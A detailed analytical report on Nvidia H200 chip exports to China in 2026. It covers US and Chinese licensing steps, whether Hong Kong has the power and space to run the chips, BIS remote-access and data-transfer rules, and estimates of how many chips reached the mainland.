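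Reuters' summary opens by saying that small batches "have been allowed to enter mainland China". But it leaves out the word "most" when it says Beijing wants the companies to keep "the hardware" outside, so it is easy to misread as meaning all the chips. Techmeme's *Sources*, a news aggregator's summary of the Financial Times article, is more exact and says the companies receive the chips "at their mainland China facilities". The Asia Business Daily likewise describes chips for use in Hong Kong as additional to the limited quantity that companies could bring into the mainland.

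Reuters' reporting in November supports the Financial Times' account. Three people told Reuters that China had allowed some H200s to enter in recent months but had not approved large-volume imports. One of them gave the figure of about 10,000 per company. Reuters did not name the recipients, and some of its sources may also have spoken to the Financial Times.

Public statements from Nvidia and Washington cannot settle the matter. AsiaOne quoted Kessler's July testimony about "minimal exports" to China, but Quaggin reported that Kessler was counting the mainland and Hong Kong together. Nvidia said that H200s shipped to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on July 26. At about $27,000 per chip, the price reported in December, 20,000 chips would have brought in $540 million, or 0.6% of that revenue. This is consistent with Nvidia's statement,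 but the company's accounts normally include Hong Kong under China, and some of the chips may have shipped after the quarter ended.

The chips very probably reached the mainland. The Financial Times reported it directly, and Reuters later cited sources who said Beijing had let some H200s in, while The Next Web drew an inference from the terms. Neither ByteDance nor Tencent has confirmed a delivery, and the reports do not identify the data centres or establish whether the chips were running by August.

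### One order from licence to delivery

Suppose ByteDance wants one lot of 10,000 H200s in Lenovo servers. The reports and the published US rules suggest these steps, though their order is partly a guess.

1. **US licence.** Nvidia or Lenovo obtains a licence that names ByteDance as the buyer. Washington has not published the licences, so ByteDance's exact allowance and any limits on where it may install the chips are unknown.

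2. **Purchase order.** ByteDance orders 1,250 servers. The price is unknown, as is whether Lenovo wants a deposit before Beijing has decided.

3. **Application in China.** ByteDance tells officials how many chips it wants and what for. It also has to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to Feng's summary of The Information. The reports do not say which office takes the application or whether a company applies before it places the order.

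4. **Decision.** The NDRC approves or refuses the order, or perhaps cuts it. Its criteria and timetable are unknown, and so is whether it gives its answer in writing.

5. **Passage through the United States.** The chips go through the American laboratory test and the importer pays the duty. The timing of this step is unclear, but the stockpile in Hong Kong in November suggests that many chips made the journey before Beijing had approved their import.

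6. **Mainland customs.** Officers let the servers across the border. In January customs had told its agents that the H200 was not permitted, and no report says when that instruction ended or how an officer can tell an approved shipment from any other.

7. **Installation and use.** ByteDance installs the servers and, if the July terms apply, trains models on them with public data. Whether anyone inspects the site is unknown.

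ByteDance would then have 65,000 or 90,000 chips left in its US-licensed allowance. It could apply for another lot, leave the chips unbought or take them to Hong Kong. It isn't clear whether taking them to Hong Kong would need a new decision from Beijing. Regulators reportedly told companies that they can use Hong Kong, which sounds like a general permission, but the NDRC reportedly approves purchases, and ByteDance would still have to purchase the chips it takes there.

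## Could Hong Kong supply enough power to run the chips?

The Hong Kong condition could leave ByteDance and Tencent with up to 180,000 chips to place outside the mainland. The city's existing data centres could probably run 20,000 H200s, and planned sites could take far more from about 2029, so the Tom's Hardware headline claim that Hong Kong "can't power them" is too sweeping. But the space vacant in 2026 was too small for 180,000, and much of it was in buildings poorly suited to AI servers.

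### How much power does one chip need?

An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the eight chips in a standard server draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. The server's ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans also use power. Nvidia lists a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for its own eight-chip server, the DGX H200, or about 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Servers from Lenovo and other makers will differ a little.

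A data centre also uses electricity to cool its servers, and it loses some in transformers and backup batteries. Engineers measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by what its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.4, each H200 adds about 1.8 kilowatts to Hong Kong's electricity demand.

The 1.4 figure is an assumption. *Hong Kong Data Center Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Study* (2026), by the environmental group The Green Earth, used 1.3 for a large new site, and mainland China requires 1.25 or better from new data centres. Hong Kong has no legal limit and many older buildings, so a somewhat worse average is plausible. Little public data is available to test this. When The Green Earth asked for the energy performance of the government's own data centres, officials refused, citing "security". At 1.3, the totals below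 would be about 7% lower.

| H200s | What the number represents | Computing load | Total load at a PUE of 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | The two lots that Beijing admitted to the mainland | 25.5 MW | 36 MW |
| 100,000 | One company's US-licensed allowance, on the higher figure | 127.5 MW | 179 MW |
| 180,000 | What ByteDance and Tencent would have left over | 229.5 MW | 321 MW |
| 600,000 | The stockpile reported in Hong Kong in November | 765 MW | 1,071 MW |

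If the lower figure for the allowance is right, the remaining 130,000 chips would need 166 megawatts for computing and 232 megawatts in total.

The calculation assumes that every server draws its maximum power, which overstates the load for most of the day. But an operator still has to provide for that maximum, because a training run can push thousands of servers close to it at once. The calculation also leaves out the cluster's switches and storage, which add to the load.

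### What does the 581-megawatt figure count?

Press accounts compared the chips with an installed capacity of about 581 megawatts for the whole city. TechRepublic took that figure from Tom's Hardware, but it had appeared five months earlier in the study by The Green Earth, which attributes it to "industry estimates". The Chinese version, The Green Earth's *香港數據中心用電及碳排量研究* (2026), credits the surveying trade, the professionals who measure and value buildings. Neither version names a firm, so the method behind the figure is hard to check.

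The study defines the 581 megawatts as the "IT load capacity" of 47 operators at the end of 2025, which covers computing equipment and excludes cooling. The computing load in the table is therefore the right comparison, and on that basis 180,000 H200s would take up 40% of the city's capacity. Their total load would be 55% of the same figure, but that total includes cooling, which the capacity figure leaves out.

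Other firms give different figures for the city's capacity. CBRE's *2026 Asia Pacific Data Centre Trends & Outlook* (2026) put live capacity at 687 megawatts in early 2026, after the property consultancy widened the set of buildings it tracks. Knight Frank's *Data Centres* (2026), a forecast by another consultancy, has a series for Hong Kong that rises from 533 megawatts to 645 and then 713. The stockpile of 600,000 chips would need more power than any of these figures, so the city's data centres could not run all of it even if every bank, telecoms company and cloud provider in Hong Kong switched off its own servers.

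But installed capacity is a poor guide to how much power a new tenant could use. Government statistics compiled by The Green Earth show that all of the city's data centres consumed 7,131 terajoules of electricity in 2023, including cooling, or about 226 megawatts on average. They drew so much less than their capacity partly because tenants reserve more power than they use and new buildings take years to fill. ByteDance couldn't use power that a bank has reserved, even if the bank leaves half of it idle.

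### How much space is vacant?

Hong Kong had more vacant data-centre space than any of its main regional rivals when Beijing set its terms. Its vacancy rate in the first quarter of 2026 was 18%, against 6% in Tokyo, 4.5% in Sydney and 2% in Singapore, according to CBRE's *Global Data Center Trends 2026* (2026). About 124 of Hong Kong's 687 megawatts of data-centre capacity were therefore vacant, half of the 248 megawatts that CBRE found available across the four cities.

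Property firms usually count the power available to tenants' equipment. If CBRE did so here, 124 megawatts would run about 97,000 H200s. If its figure includes cooling, the number falls to about 69,000. On paper, Hong Kong had room for most or all of the H200s that one of the two companies would have left over, but not for both.

Less of that space was available in practice. Vacancy had fallen from 28% a year earlier, and CBRE expected it to keep falling for another 12 to 18 months because developers were finishing few new buildings. Average monthly rents had risen over the same year from $270 to $295 per kilowatt. At the newer rate, space for one H200 and its share of a server would cost about $4,500 a year, a sixth of the chip's reported $27,000 price. That expense is considerable but probably wouldn't stop a company the size of Tencent.

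The vacancies were also concentrated in older buildings, which are less suitable for the chips. Newer sites typically had 10% to 15% of their space free and older ones often had more, according to CBRE. Developers completed data centres with a computing load of just over 150 megawatts between 2022 and 2025, according to figures from the property firm JLL in w.media's *Hong Kong poised for AI-driven growth surge* (2026). If those are roughly the buildings that CBRE calls newer, they had 15 to 23 megawatts free, enough for 12,000 to 18,000 H200s. This estimate combines two firms' data and could easily be off by half, but it suggests that the newer buildings could hold one or two lots of 10,000 chips and not much more.

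### Can the older buildings cool AI servers?

A data centre distributes power and cooling by the rack, the metal frame that holds the servers. Operators designed most of Hong Kong's data centres for 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack, while AI work needs 40 or more, according to CBRE. Four H200 servers in one rack draw 40.8 kilowatts.

Operators don't have to put four servers in one rack. A 15-kilowatt rack can run one H200 server with some power to spare, although a 5-kilowatt rack can't run any. The H200 is easier to place than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the company sells in complete liquid-cooled racks that draw around 120 kilowatts. Most of the city's buildings couldn't accommodate those racks.

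Spreading the servers out takes floor space, however, and Hong Kong is short of land. One lot of 10,000 chips would fill about 310 racks with four servers in each, or 1,250 with one. At one server per rack, 180,000 chips would need 22,500 racks. China Mobile's new centre in the Fo Tan district, which covers more than a million square feet, can hold up to 10,000 racks.

It also lengthens the cables between chips, and free space scattered over several buildings would be worse. This is a much bigger handicap for training than for inference. JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025) draws a similar distinction, concluding that high land and power costs limit Hong Kong's appeal for training, while its network connections suit it to inference.

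This fits poorly with Beijing's reported plan to admit the H200 for training. It isn't clear that the plan's limits on use apply to chips in Hong Kong. If they do, officials were pointing companies towards a city that property firms recommend for work other than training.

Hong Kong has some buildings that suit dense AI servers. The American operator Equinix has opened a data centre there called HK6, which has liquid cooling (Telecompaper, *Equinix opens AI-ready data centre in Hong Kong*). HK6 can handle more than 50 kilowatts per rack and will have over 3,550 racks when complete (Lau, 2026, *Navigating Asia's Digital Infrastructure*). But China Daily (2026) reported in June that Equinix planned to start with 1,000 racks and that financial companies had made most of the early commitments.

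Hong Kong's current AI computing power is small compared with what the chips covered by the licences would provide. Lau, who works for the government's investment promotion agency, wrote that a planned site with 180,000 petaflops would have 36 times the city's current computing power, which puts the current total at about 5,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Lau did not say what numerical precision these figures assume. If they assume 16 bits, which is common for AI computing, one lot of 10,000 H200s, at roughly one petaflop each, would have about twice the computing power of the whole city.

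### Is the grid short of electricity?

Hong Kong used about 5,200 megawatts of electricity on average in 2023, according to the same government statistics. At full load, the 180,000 chips would add 6% to that, and 600,000 would add about a fifth. If the 180,000 chips ran at 70% of their maximum over a year, they would use about 2 billion kilowatt-hours, more than the 1.67 billion that the city's largest electricity user, the railway operator MTR, used in 2024.

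A 6% increase alone does not show that the city lacks the power stations to supply it. CBRE rated power constraints on new data centres in Hong Kong as "medium", the same as in Japan and Australia and less severe than in Singapore and South Korea. But in the same report, CBRE called the city's power inadequate for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips and have needs similar to those of ByteDance and Tencent.

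The more immediate problem is getting a large supply to a particular building. Developers wait about five years for a power allocation, according to w.media's *Hyperscale, AI drive APAC’S DC growth amid power, regulatory constraints* (2026). A company that applied when Beijing's terms became public in August 2026 might get its connection in 2031, so investors look for old industrial buildings that already have large power allocations, whatever their current use. CBRE noted that converting them is expensive and slow.

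The delay also has a political side. Xu and Zhang argue in *For Hong Kong to succeed in AI, energy cannot be an afterthought* that data centres in a dense city compete for electricity with hospitals, schools and housing. They want Hong Kong to draw on the rest of the Greater Bay Area, which includes Macau and nine mainland cities. That would not help with the leftover H200s, because Beijing wants those chips to stay on Hong Kong's side of the customs border with the mainland.

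### Do the companies already have data centres there?

Engadget wrote that ByteDance and Tencent don't currently have data centres in Hong Kong. This can't be true of Tencent in the ordinary sense, because its cloud business lists Hong Kong as a region where customers can rent its servers. Alibaba's does too. Either company may lease the buildings, so Engadget could still be right if it meant that Tencent doesn't own data centres there. ByteDance's position is less clear.

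CBRE lists mainland technology and e-commerce firms among the main sources of demand for data centre space in Hong Kong. China Money Network's *Hong Kong’s Path to Data Center Dominance Faces $2.6 Billion Financing Test* (2026) describes the city's data centres as reliant on Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance because North American investors now prefer sites backed by large US technology companies.

A company with existing data center space would have an easier start than a newcomer because it would already have staff and network links and could replace older servers with H200s. The gain would be modest, since a rack that held ordinary cloud servers may not have enough power or cooling for even one H200 server.

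The person who described the Hong Kong condition to the Financial Times as a dilemma evidently did not think these advantages were enough. The person said all the companies needed H200s, but everyone "struggles to find a way to use them in Hong Kong". The remark is not specific to electricity, and could equally refer to a shortage of suitable buildings or uncertainty about the legal limits on use.

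### What could new construction add?

CBRE counted another 653 megawatts that developers had announced or started in Hong Kong by early 2026, while The Green Earth gives 671. Most of this is some years away. CBRE called the near-term pipeline modest and expected the largest addition to come from Sandy Ridge, a site near the mainland border that should begin operating in 2029.

In March 2026, the Hong Kong government chose a mainland company, Range Intelligent Computing Technology, to develop Sandy Ridge. The site will need 220 megawatts of power. The Green Earth treated that figure as the computing load alone, which would be enough for about 170,000 H200s. If it already includes cooling, the site could run about 130,000. So if Range gave ByteDance and Tencent the whole site, it could house nearly all the chips they would have left over.

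The project is also uncertain. Range was the only bidder, and in September it was seeking about HK$20 billion ($2.6 billion) in loans while bankers doubted its ability to repay them and its plans for the site, according to China Money Network. Lau said the project would reach full computing capacity in 2032. By then the chips would be up to eight years old, and companies would be unlikely to lease a new building for them.

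Smaller projects will arrive sooner. The property group Goodman is converting an industrial building into a 50-megawatt data centre that it planned to open in 2026. If that figure is computing load, the building could run about 39,000 H200s, though Lau links Goodman's expansion to existing demand from large cloud companies. The city's Science Park and the AI company SenseTime also plan to build a 40,000-petaflop centre in three stages by 2030, according to *Hong Kong Science Park, SenseTime partner to build home-grown AI data centre* (Jiang, 2026). If "home-grown" extends to the processors, the centre will not use Nvidia chips.

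Hong Kong probably had enough power and space for 20,000 H200s in 2026, although the companies might have had to split them between buildings. One company's 100,000 chips would have needed slightly more than all the vacant capacity in the city, so housing them depended on new construction. ByteDance and Tencent could install their combined 180,000 in 2029 at the earliest, and only if Sandy Ridge or several smaller projects opened on time and most of the new capacity went to them.

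Running the 600,000 chips in the November stockpile is beyond anything now planned in Hong Kong. Their computing load of 765 megawatts would take up almost all of the vacant and future capacity that CBRE counted, leaving almost none for other customers. Hong Kong could still store the chips, since they need no electricity in a warehouse.

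## Which US and Chinese rules apply when a mainland company uses H200s in Hong Kong?

A mainland company that installs H200s in Hong Kong needs a US export licence, because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. It does not need mainland import approval, because Hong Kong lies outside the mainland customs border. China's rules on data leaving the mainland also apply, and limit what the company can train on the chips.

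### Where each government draws the border

Until 2020, US export rules listed Hong Kong separately from China and let it receive some goods that China could not. In July of that year, President Trump ordered agencies to end this difference, and BIS did so for export controls that December in *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020). BIS deleted nearly every mention of Hong Kong from the rules rather than adding it to the list of restricted destinations, according to Steptoe's *Hong Kong Removed as a Separate Destination from China Under the EAR*. Exporters now check the entry for China to see whether a shipment to Hong Kong needs a licence, as Barr (2020) explained in *BIS Removes Hong Kong as a 'Separate Destination' under the EAR*.

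Chinese customs practice did not change. Hong Kong still handled more than half of China's chip imports between January and May 2026, worth about $124 billion, according to The Next Web.

If ByteDance later moves its H200s from Hong Kong to Shenzhen, it needs Chinese import approval, because China treats the move as an import. US rules treat Hong Kong and the mainland as one country, and they define an "in-country transfer" as a change of end use or end user. ByteDance might therefore need no new US permission to move its own chips for the same purpose, unless its licence names a site.

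### Why Hong Kong and not Singapore?

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for end users located in China or Macau. It covers Hong Kong as part of China, though it does not mention Hong Kong by name. If a mainland company asked to put H200s in Singapore or Malaysia instead, officials would start from a presumption of denial, because the rule keeps that policy for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.

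A Chinese company that wants to own H200s outside the mainland customs border can therefore do so only in Hong Kong or Macau, and Macau is tiny. This probably explains why regulators pointed companies to Hong Kong, whether or not they would have accepted somewhere else.

In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, BIS restated that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. On June 17, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also covers servers and other equipment containing the chips.

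The requirement dates from November 2023, but exporters had begun to doubt that it still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce that system. BIS answered that it had stopped enforcing only the parts that the AI Diffusion Rule had added. Exporters therefore have to trace who ultimately owns a customer before they ship, according to a lawyers' note on Mondaq (2026).

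BIS's May guidance restated a 2023 rule. An H200 going to Hong Kong needs a licence whoever receives it, so the guidance matters instead for a Chinese company's subsidiary in a place like Singapore. The Next Web wrongly described the guidance as extending the licence requirement and addressing a loophole that a Hong Kong data centre would otherwise open.

### What does a US licence require of a Hong Kong site?

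The licences are secret, so the January rule is the best guide to their terms. Under it, an applicant has to describe the physical security of the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the chips, which is hard to do without describing a particular building. A company whose application described a data centre in Inner Mongolia might therefore have to ask BIS for an amendment before installing the chips in Hong Kong.

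The rule is more detailed about remote use. The applicant must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Military users and companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign organisations, may not have remote access. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to give the parameters of models trained on them to any user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

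These conditions are aimed at cloud businesses such as Tencent's. A company that trains its own models with its own staff has no cloud customers to list, and the rule does not require it to name employees. However, if a Hong Kong subsidiary owns the chips and its parent in Beijing uses them, BIS might regard the parent as a remote customer. The company can avoid this dispute by listing the parent.

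The Entity List's restrictions may also come to cover more companies. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending them to companies that listed firms own, then suspended it. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). If the rule takes effect after that, some buyers or cloud customers who qualify now may no longer qualify.

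### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it was not allowed to buy by renting them in another country. In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through data centres "in third countries", and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

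The rule requires a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million across all the chips involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. They would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw about one megawatt. An order of 10,000 H200s is about 13 times the threshold.

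A company cannot avoid the rule by spreading its chips among several buildings, because BIS counts linked data centres together. To stay under the threshold, it would have to divide its 10,000 chips among 14 sites that shared no work, and then it could not use them together for one large training run.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose video apps depend on such systems, but it presumably would not cover training a general language model.

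### Does the rule affect H200s already licensed for Hong Kong?

The BIS rule probably changes little for a company that uses its own H200s in Hong Kong. It applies to data centres anywhere, so a Hong Kong site that runs H200s for Tencent appears to fall under it, even though BIS was aiming at third countries. But those chips already needed a licence. The practical effect depends on where they were when the rule began.

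- **Still with the supplier.** The exporter needed a licence before and needs one now. BIS can judge a new application under the November rule as well as the January one. Some shipments already on the way qualify for a 30-day grace period.
- **In a Hong Kong warehouse.** The rule covers later transfers and changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. Installing the chips for the buyer named in the licence is hardly a change of use, because BIS licensed them for a Chinese company in the first place. Passing them to another company would be a transfer, but the January rule already put transfers within China under a presumption of denial.
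- **Already running in Hong Kong.** This is the least certain case. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or "face future export restrictions". An operator could argue that the original licence already authorises the use, which seems the natural reading if BIS approved both the buyer and the site. An operator that wants more chips later would still be wise to ask.

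The May guidance let bona fide data-centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The November rule, with its 90-day clause, appears to be that notice for large sites serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". Those claims pose a greater risk to an operator that relied on the old opinions about cloud computing than to a company using H200s that BIS had licensed to it.

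The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, when the Federal Register published it. Only data centres that were already serving Chinese companies get a 90-day delay, which ends on February 17, 2027. Public comments are due by January 19, 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime. Two news reports got the timing wrong. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), wrote on November 16 that the rule "took effect immediately", and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) applied the 90-day delay to the whole rule.

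### Sending training data from the mainland to Hong Kong

Mainland engineers can use chips in Hong Kong over network links, as The Next Web noted. The distance is not much of an obstacle. Fifteen trillion words or word fragments, a plausible amount of text for training a large language model, take up about 60 terabytes. A connection carrying ten gigabits a second could move that in about 13 hours, or a petabyte of video in about nine days.

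The law is a bigger obstacle. China's data laws, like its customs rules, treat Hong Kong as outside the mainland. A company that copies data from a server in Beijing to one in Hong Kong has exported that data, even if it owns both servers. The main laws are the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 1, 2026, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026 Comparisons* (2026). In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Cory (2026) said that companies have to classify their data, keep it in the country and seek approval to move it, and that the state has broad discretion.

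The strictest rules cover "important data". According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), this is data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if compromised, and industry regulators list what counts. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major networks, must store important data in China. Other companies need a security assessment to export it once officials have notified them that they hold it, according to Conventus Law.

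For personal data, the requirements depend mostly on how many people it describes. The Cyberspace Administration of China set the current thresholds in March 2024, counting from January 1 of each year:

| People whose data the company exports | What the company needs |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 100,000, with no sensitive data | No clearance |
| 100,000 to 1 million, or fewer than 10,000 if the data is sensitive | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification |
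| More than 1 million, or more than 10,000 if the data is sensitive | A security assessment by the regulator |

Sensitive data includes medical records, financial accounts and precise location. Operators of critical information infrastructure need an assessment to export any amount of personal data, except for some business purposes. ByteDance and Tencent each have hundreds of millions of users, so almost any useful collection of their user data would need an assessment. They could try to anonymise the data, but the law requires that nobody be able to re-identify the people in it, which is hard to guarantee for private messages.

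Text from the open web is easier to use, but some legal doubt remains because it contains the names and details of far more than a million people, and the 2024 thresholds do not explicitly exempt information that people have made public. A company can avoid much of the problem by using a server in Hong Kong to collect web pages directly, so that it does not export the data from the mainland.

If the ban on sensitive data that The Information reported in July also applies in Hong Kong, it would already prevent the companies from using much of the data that would need an assessment.

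### Is it easier within the Greater Bay Area?

Some companies have an easier way to send personal data from the mainland to Hong Kong, and Tencent is better placed to use it than ByteDance. In December 2023 the Cyberspace Administration and Hong Kong's technology bureau introduced a standard contract for sending personal data between Hong Kong and nine mainland cities, including Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The sender and recipient sign the contract, assess the risks and file the contract with the authorities on their own side. The contract can cover any number of people, so a company can use it for transfers that would otherwise need a security assessment.

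Both parties must be registered in the area. Tencent is based in Shenzhen, so it qualifies. ByteDance is based in Beijing and would have to act through a subsidiary that is in one of the nine cities and controls the data itself. The contract also bars the recipient from passing the data to anyone outside the area, so letting engineers in Beijing open files stored in Hong Kong might breach it.

The arrangement does not cover important data, and it does not change the status of the chips.

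### An example: a Beijing team trains on its own chips

Suppose a Beijing company has bought 10,000 H200s within its US-licensed allowance. It installs them in a leased Hong Kong data centre that opens in December 2026, and its engineers in Beijing train a language model on them over a private line. The company has to consider the following permissions.

| Permission | Who gives it | Does the company need it? |
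| --- | --- | --- |
| US export licence | BIS | Yes. The licence must cover the company as end user, and perhaps the Hong Kong site. |
| Licence under the November rule | BIS | The site is above the threshold. A licence that already covers this buyer and use probably suffices, but the company should confirm it. |
| Approval to buy the chips | NDRC | Unclear. Beijing's reported permission to use Hong Kong may not cover the purchase. |
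| Import approval | NDRC | No, as long as the chips stay in Hong Kong. |
| Hong Kong import licence | Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department | Perhaps. The city licenses listed strategic goods, which can include powerful computers and encryption equipment. |
| Clearance to export training data | Cyberspace Administration of China | It depends on the data. |

The private line does not need a separate permit if the company leases it from a licensed carrier, but a 2017 notice from the industry ministry restricts such lines to a company's internal use. Training its own model should count as internal use, but selling computing power to mainland customers over the line would not.

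The team's choice of data matters most. If it uses English web pages collected in Hong Kong, it exports no data from the mainland. Adding chat logs from five million users in Beijing requires a security assessment, which can take 45 working days or longer after the regulator accepts the application. Adding maps or industrial records that officials have classed as important data also requires an assessment, regardless of how many people they describe.

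When training ends, the company can copy the model to Beijing in minutes. Mainland customs does not treat this transfer as a chip import, and the November rule formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule's separate US control on model parameters. The company could then run the model for mainland users on Chinese-made processors and leave the H200s in Hong Kong for the next training run.

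## How many H200s entered the mainland, and what happened to the rest?

Press reports suggest at least 30,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November 2026, and Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with as many as 120,000. About 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong. Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them when it announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

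### The figures in date order

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the first official account on July 14, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne. Quaggin reported that he called the quantity "trivial" and was counting mainland China and Hong Kong together. His answer covered shipments under US licences, not smuggled chips. Reuters' sources had said in mid-May that no buyer had received any H200s, so the first licensed chips probably left in the two months before he spoke.

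Nvidia's accounts support Kessler. In its report for the quarter that ended on July 26, Nvidia put Hopper shipments to China at less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. The company had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments" under its US licences, and blamed restrictions by the Chinese government. Kessler did have a reason to make the number sound small, since at the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, accused Trump of using export controls as a bargaining chip and weakening safeguards by licensing advanced chips for China.

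Later press figures are much larger. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 20,000 chips between them and that Nvidia was holding about 500,000. On November 6, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and by then also its interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

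| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 14 | "Very few" | Licensed H200 exports to the mainland and Hong Kong | Kessler, on the record |
| Quarter to July 26 | Under $890 million | Hopper shipments to China | Nvidia, in its quarterly report |
| August | About 20,000 | H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | Financial Times, from unnamed sources |
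| August | About 500,000 | H200s that Nvidia was holding | Financial Times |
| Quarter to October 25 | $2.4 billion | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Kress, on the record |
| November 6 | About 10,000 each | H200s that "several" internet companies had obtained | Reuters, from one unnamed source |
| November 6 | About 600,000 | H200s stored in Hong Kong | Reuters, from two unnamed sources |

### How many chips did Nvidia sell?

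Nvidia reports its Chinese sales in dollars, so estimating the number of chips requires the price, which neither Nvidia nor its customers have published. The best available figure is $27,000 per chip, which Reuters reported in December 2025, before Washington introduced its 25% duty. The duty probably did not raise the price, because Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of it on to customers. By October, sellers on the unofficial market in mainland China were asking far more, but their prices reflect how few chips Beijing had let in, so they are a poor guide to what Nvidia charged.

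| Price per chip | H200s that $2.4 billion would buy | Value of 600,000 H200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 120,000 | $12.0 billion |
| $27,000 | 89,000 | $16.2 billion |
| $35,000 | 69,000 | $21.0 billion |

At $27,000 per chip, Nvidia sold about 89,000 H200s to China between late July and late October. The true number may be somewhat lower, since "licensed Hopper data centre products" could include other equipment sold with the chips. The H20 is also a licensed Hopper product, but it probably contributed little because Beijing had rejected it. The $890 million ceiling for the previous quarter is equivalent to 33,000 chips. Nvidia therefore sold at most 122,000 H200s to China over the two quarters.

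In August, Nvidia (2026) left these sales out of its $108 billion revenue forecast for the quarter. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and the Chinese sales made up almost a third of the difference. They were only about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres worldwide.

### How many of those chips reached the mainland?

Nvidia's reported sales to China can include H200s that have not reached the mainland. Its China figures normally include Hong Kong, and it records revenue when a customer takes control of the goods, which can happen long before anyone installs them. If Lenovo bought H200s to build into servers for Tencent, Nvidia could count the sale while the servers were still in a Hong Kong warehouse.

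There is less evidence on deliveries. The Financial Times reported two deliveries of about 10,000 chips each by August, and Reuters' source for the November figure spoke of "several" companies. At 10,000 chips per company, three companies would account for 30,000 chips and five for 50,000. If Nvidia sold 89,000 chips in the October quarter alone, about 40,000 to 60,000 of them went somewhere other than those companies' mainland data centres. The remainder would be larger if Nvidia had booked the first 20,000 chips in the July quarter.

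More companies may have received a batch of 10,000 chips than the word "several" suggests. Nine batches would total 90,000 chips, almost exactly what $2.4 billion buys at $27,000 each, and Washington had approved around ten buyers by May. But the $27,000 price could easily be wrong by a quarter, and no source has described nine deliveries.

Some H200s also entered outside this system. According to AsiaOne, three people told Reuters that intermediaries had shipped small quantities by indirect routes, but they did not say how many. Nvidia's China sales may not include these chips, because a smuggler could have bought them in another country.

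The mainland total is therefore probably between 30,000 and 90,000 chips, plus an unknown but apparently small number that came in unofficially. The lower half has more direct support. Even 90,000 would be less than half of the 200,000 that The Information reported in July as a possible limit.

### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong?

Reuters described the 600,000 chips as awaiting shipment to the mainland but did not name their owner or say whether anyone had paid for them. Nvidia, the Hong Kong government and four of the likely buyers (Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent) did not respond to its questions.

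Nvidia's revenue shows that Chinese companies cannot have bought most of them. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would have brought in $16.2 billion, about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. Nvidia would have had to sell them for $4,000 each to match the $2.4 billion that Kress reported.

Server makers could own some of the stock. Nvidia might record a sale to a Taiwanese manufacturer under Taiwan, even if the finished servers were bound for China, so the $2.4 billion would not include it. But a manufacturer would take a large risk by buying billions of dollars' worth of chips for customers who did not yet have import approval. Nvidia could have spared manufacturers that risk by keeping ownership of the chips while a partner or freight company stored them.

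Nvidia is therefore the most likely owner of most of the stockpile, which fits the Financial Times' report that the company held 500,000 chips in August. Chinese customers may still have ordered or reserved many of them. They had asked for more than two million by December 2025, and Nvidia says it doesn't take payment for chips it hasn't delivered.

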